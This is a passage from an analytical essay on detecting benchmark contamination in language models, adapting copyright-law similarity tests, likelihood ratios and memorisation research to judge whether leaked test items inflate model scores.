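*Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, by the computer scientists Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, turns the comparison step into a number. It compares how hard a work is to produce with and without the original. The cost of producing a work is the length of a computer program M that outputs it, plus the logarithm of the program's running time t:

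cost = |M| + log t

LK(y | b) is the lowest possible cost of producing y when the program can use material b for free. (The letters stand for the mathematicians Levin and Kolmogorov.) The similarity between an original x and a later work y is then:

similarity(x, y) = LK(y | background) − LK(y | background and x)

The background contains the unprotected parts of both works and other relevant material, such as earlier works or a description of an operating system. If the shortest program is 400 bits long without access to the original and 100 bits long with it, the similarity is 300 bits. If access to the original doesn't shorten the program, the similarity is zero.

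In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would submit the shortest program it could find that uses the original, and the defendant the shortest it could find that does not. The court would score each program on its length and the logarithm of its running time, then subtract one score from the other. Running time counts so that neither side gains from a short program that tries every possible text until it finds the right one. The measure uses only the logarithm to avoid rewarding mere effort, which copyright does not protect.

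Merger needs no special rule here. If the idea is in the background and there are eight reasonable ways to express it, a program can specify the right one with three bits, since 2³ = 8, so even a verbatim copy has a similarity of only about three bits. Scheffler and colleagues make this argument about *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), where the court refused to protect text about a sweepstakes because there were so few ways to write it. In the MBPP example, if the background includes the set comparison, a program likewise has little left to specify beyond the names and the written-out `if` and `else`.

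The measure is closely related to the likelihood ratio. An ideal code represents a text of probability p in −log₂ p bits. If we treat the measure as the difference between two such code lengths, one with the original available and one without, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the text's probability with the original divided by its probability without it. A difference of three bits corresponds to a ratio of eight. The calibrated score in membership inference has the same form, since it subtracts a reference model's log-likelihood from the target model's.

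Scheffler and colleagues avoided probabilities because a court has only the two works and no record of what other people might have written. Evaluators are better placed to estimate probabilities because they can ask many solvers to attempt the same task.

No general method exists for computing the lowest possible cost, so in practice the measure depends on how clever each side's programmers are. Small differences between the two costs are also unreliable when both costs are large. The parties must agree on the background beforehand, and either may try to manipulate it. For example, a defendant could ask to include in the background two strings that each look random but produce the disputed work when added together.

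Scheffler and colleagues report that their framework agrees with the courts in every case they examined. This is weaker support than it seems, because the courts' findings are among the framework's inputs. Their analysis of *Altai* relies on the court's conclusion that everything in OSCAR 3.5 was either unprotected or unlike ADAPTER, so a similarity near zero follows almost automatically.

The measure also shows only how much the original would help someone working as efficiently as possible, not whether anyone used it, which is the harder question for an evaluator.

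### Limiting rights and weighing evidence

Evaluators filter to decide what a match proves, but courts filter mainly to decide what the plaintiff owns, so a legal filter can remove strong evidence of copying. In *Feist*, the four fictitious telephone listings were the best evidence that Feist had copied. Scheffler and colleagues put them in the free background, because most courts treat invented facts like real ones and leave them unprotected. The listings then contribute nothing to the calculated similarity.

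An evaluator can keep the procedure but has to replace the grounds for filtering:

| Ground for filtering in court | Likelihood ratio of a match | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, including efficient designs | Near 1 if almost everyone chooses the same design | Discard |
| Compatibility and other outside requirements | Near 1 if they bind every solver | Discard |
| Common programming practice | Depends on how common it is | Weight by frequency |
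| Public-domain material | From about 1 to very high | Keep unusual passages and check for a common source |
| Facts | Near 1 if true and easy to find, high if invented | Keep errors and inventions |
| Ideas and processes | Depends on how many solvers would think of them | Keep unusual ones |

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue from the legal side for a similar separation. In their view, memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for copyright infringement. A model may recite phone numbers or common idioms, which copyright does not protect. It can also infringe without reproducing any particular training image, for example by drawing a recognisable Super Mario in a new scene.

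Haviv and colleagues also object to how researchers demonstrate memorisation. Extraction tests often rely on prior knowledge of the text. In one study, researchers obtained passages from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues accept that this shows the model holds information about the book, but not that it contains a copy in the legal sense. They compare such a model to an encrypted file for which nobody has the key. The file holds all the information in the original, yet arguably isn't a copy of it.

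Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, take the opposite view. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. They argue that such a model is a copy of the data under copyright law. Memorisation happens during training, and a user's prompt only reveals it. According to Haviv and colleagues, a German court has adopted the view that a model can be a copy.

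An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute, because a score depends on what the model does in the test. Both sides' definitions are too narrow for this purpose. A model that remembers only that the answer to the question about James's letters is 624 earns the point, although nobody could reconstruct a substantial portion of the problem from that number. The objection about prior knowledge does matter. If a model can complete a solution when given the first half, that is evidence of exposure, but the benchmark provides only the question, so the evaluator should also test whether the question alone triggers the recitation.

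Haviv and colleagues recommend four questions about a model's output. Is it substantially similar to protected expression? Is the similarity literal? Does it persist across different prompts? Would similar output arise without access to the original? An evaluator can drop the word "protected" from the first question and use the rest almost unchanged. Answering the last question requires an independent baseline.

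Courts also distinguish thin from thick copyright protection. A work that consists mostly of facts or functional elements has thin protection, which covers only near-identical copies, while a novel's thick protection can extend to a paraphrase. Evaluators can similarly judge a match by how many free choices the item allowed. A five-line function allows few, so only a match in odd details is good evidence of contamination, but a looser resemblance may be enough for a long program.

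Copyright protection for an element of a program can also shrink as the element becomes standard. Similarly, if thousands of tutorials repeat the solution to a famous benchmark, its odd choices will start to appear in independent work and will look ordinary against a baseline of recent solutions. Using solutions written before the benchmark's publication avoids this problem, though they may reflect older programming habits.

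### When the leak is an idea

Copyright lets anyone reuse an idea, but a leaked idea can raise a benchmark score. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, semantic duplicates raised accuracy even on items they did not duplicate. With texts that resembled MuSR items but were not duplicates, accuracy was 65.3% or 68.6%, close to the original 66.0%. The model evidently benefited from the logical structure it learned, not the wording. When a court filters out unprotected ideas, it may remove much of that structure.

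The same conflict appears in TRACER, because Di and colleagues count two tasks as contaminated even if they share only a method. Copyright usually does not protect such a method, so an evaluator who applied the court's rule would dismiss almost half of the contaminated pairs in TRACER's test set. TRACER's own filter removes only trivial tasks, which accounted for 18.61% of the pairs it would otherwise have reported.

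One reply is to use filtering only to judge whether a text came from the benchmark, and to measure the effect on the score separately, with new items or a model trained without the duplicates. A training text written independently of the benchmark may still teach the model how to solve an item. Filtering would correctly find no sign of copying, and the separate measurement would still show the gain in score.

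A gain from an idea does not count as score inflation if the model gains equally on equivalent unseen items, even if it learned the idea from a leaked solution. For example, comparing a list's length with that of its set helps on any task about repeated values.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more fundamental objection, which is that developers may no longer aim for models that generalise far beyond their training data and instead try to include every common task in that data. A narrow gain is then useful to anyone whose tasks resemble those in the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but want developers to acknowledge that they have abandoned the usual separation between training and testing. They also doubt that handling familiar kinds of task well is equivalent to handling new ones.

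### Answers with nothing left to compare

Many benchmark answers are a number or a letter. In *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), which Scheffler and colleagues also analyse, one company had used another's part numbers for screws. The numbering system determined each number from the screw's features, so assigning it involved no creative choice. A correct numerical answer follows from the question in the same way, so filtering removes it entirely.

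The likelihood ratio explains why this is right for a single answer. If a model can solve a problem unaided 95% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds of a leak by at most 1/0.95, or 1.05. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the limit is 169 (1/0.95¹⁰⁰) if the model's unaided accuracy is 95%, but only 2.7 if it is 99%. The combined evidence is therefore no better than the estimate of unaided accuracy, which the evaluator usually lacks.

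Length is a crude substitute for the number of free choices in a text. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate* (2025), which looked for the sources of AI-generated code, ignored matches of fewer than 20 tokens, or about five lines, because they may occur by chance. The MBPP check for repeated numbers has about 27 tokens and would pass this filter, although almost any Python programmer might write it. A fictitious telephone listing is much shorter but is far better evidence of copying.

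For short answers, evaluators need other evidence of a leak. The model may recite the question's exact wording or match mistakes in the answer key, and a benchmark's author can build in random choices from the start. If the model shows its reasoning, the reasoning may share unnecessary steps or odd labels with a published solution. But if the model gives only a correct letter in reply to an ordinary multiple-choice question, comparing that letter with the key cannot reveal a leak, and only changes to the items or access to the training data can provide evidence.

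### Whether the model used the text

Even a match that survives filtering does not show that the model used the leaked text. One MBPP task asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, down to the last positive term. The Stack contains a function that closely matches the benchmark's solution. Both functions are named `sum_series` and stop when `n < 1`. The task requires the steps of two but not the name, and `n <= 0` would have worked as well for whole numbers. These shared choices are some evidence that the two functions are connected, perhaps through a tutorial that both programmers had read.

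StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten perfect matches for this solution, but the model still failed the task. Its program added up every whole number below n and ignored the steps of two. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the description was harder to understand than the code was to write. A contamination report would count the item, even though the leak did not raise the model's score.

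The opposite error is also possible. A model may produce the benchmark's solution without drawing on the leaked copy, because it learned the same pattern from thousands of other programs. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so the right prompt can make it produce anything. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports only the best match will overstate the evidence. The baseline models should get the same prompts and the same number of attempts.

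Wei and colleagues prefer to examine how developers train a model. They studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a dataset whose creators repeated some of the sources they considered best up to three times. The creators also split the text at random into training and test portions, which makes the two comparable on average. A difference in how well a model predicts the two portions is therefore evidence that training caused the difference, so Wei and colleagues could estimate how repetition affected memorisation.

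Benchmark authors could use the same principle by publishing a random half of their items and keeping the rest private. If a later model does better on the published half by more than chance would explain, publication probably caused the difference, and the evaluator does not have to decide which similarities count. The comparison would still miss any gain that had spread to the private half, as happened with MuSR. Authors also have to plan the split before publication, so it cannot help with benchmarks that are already fully public.
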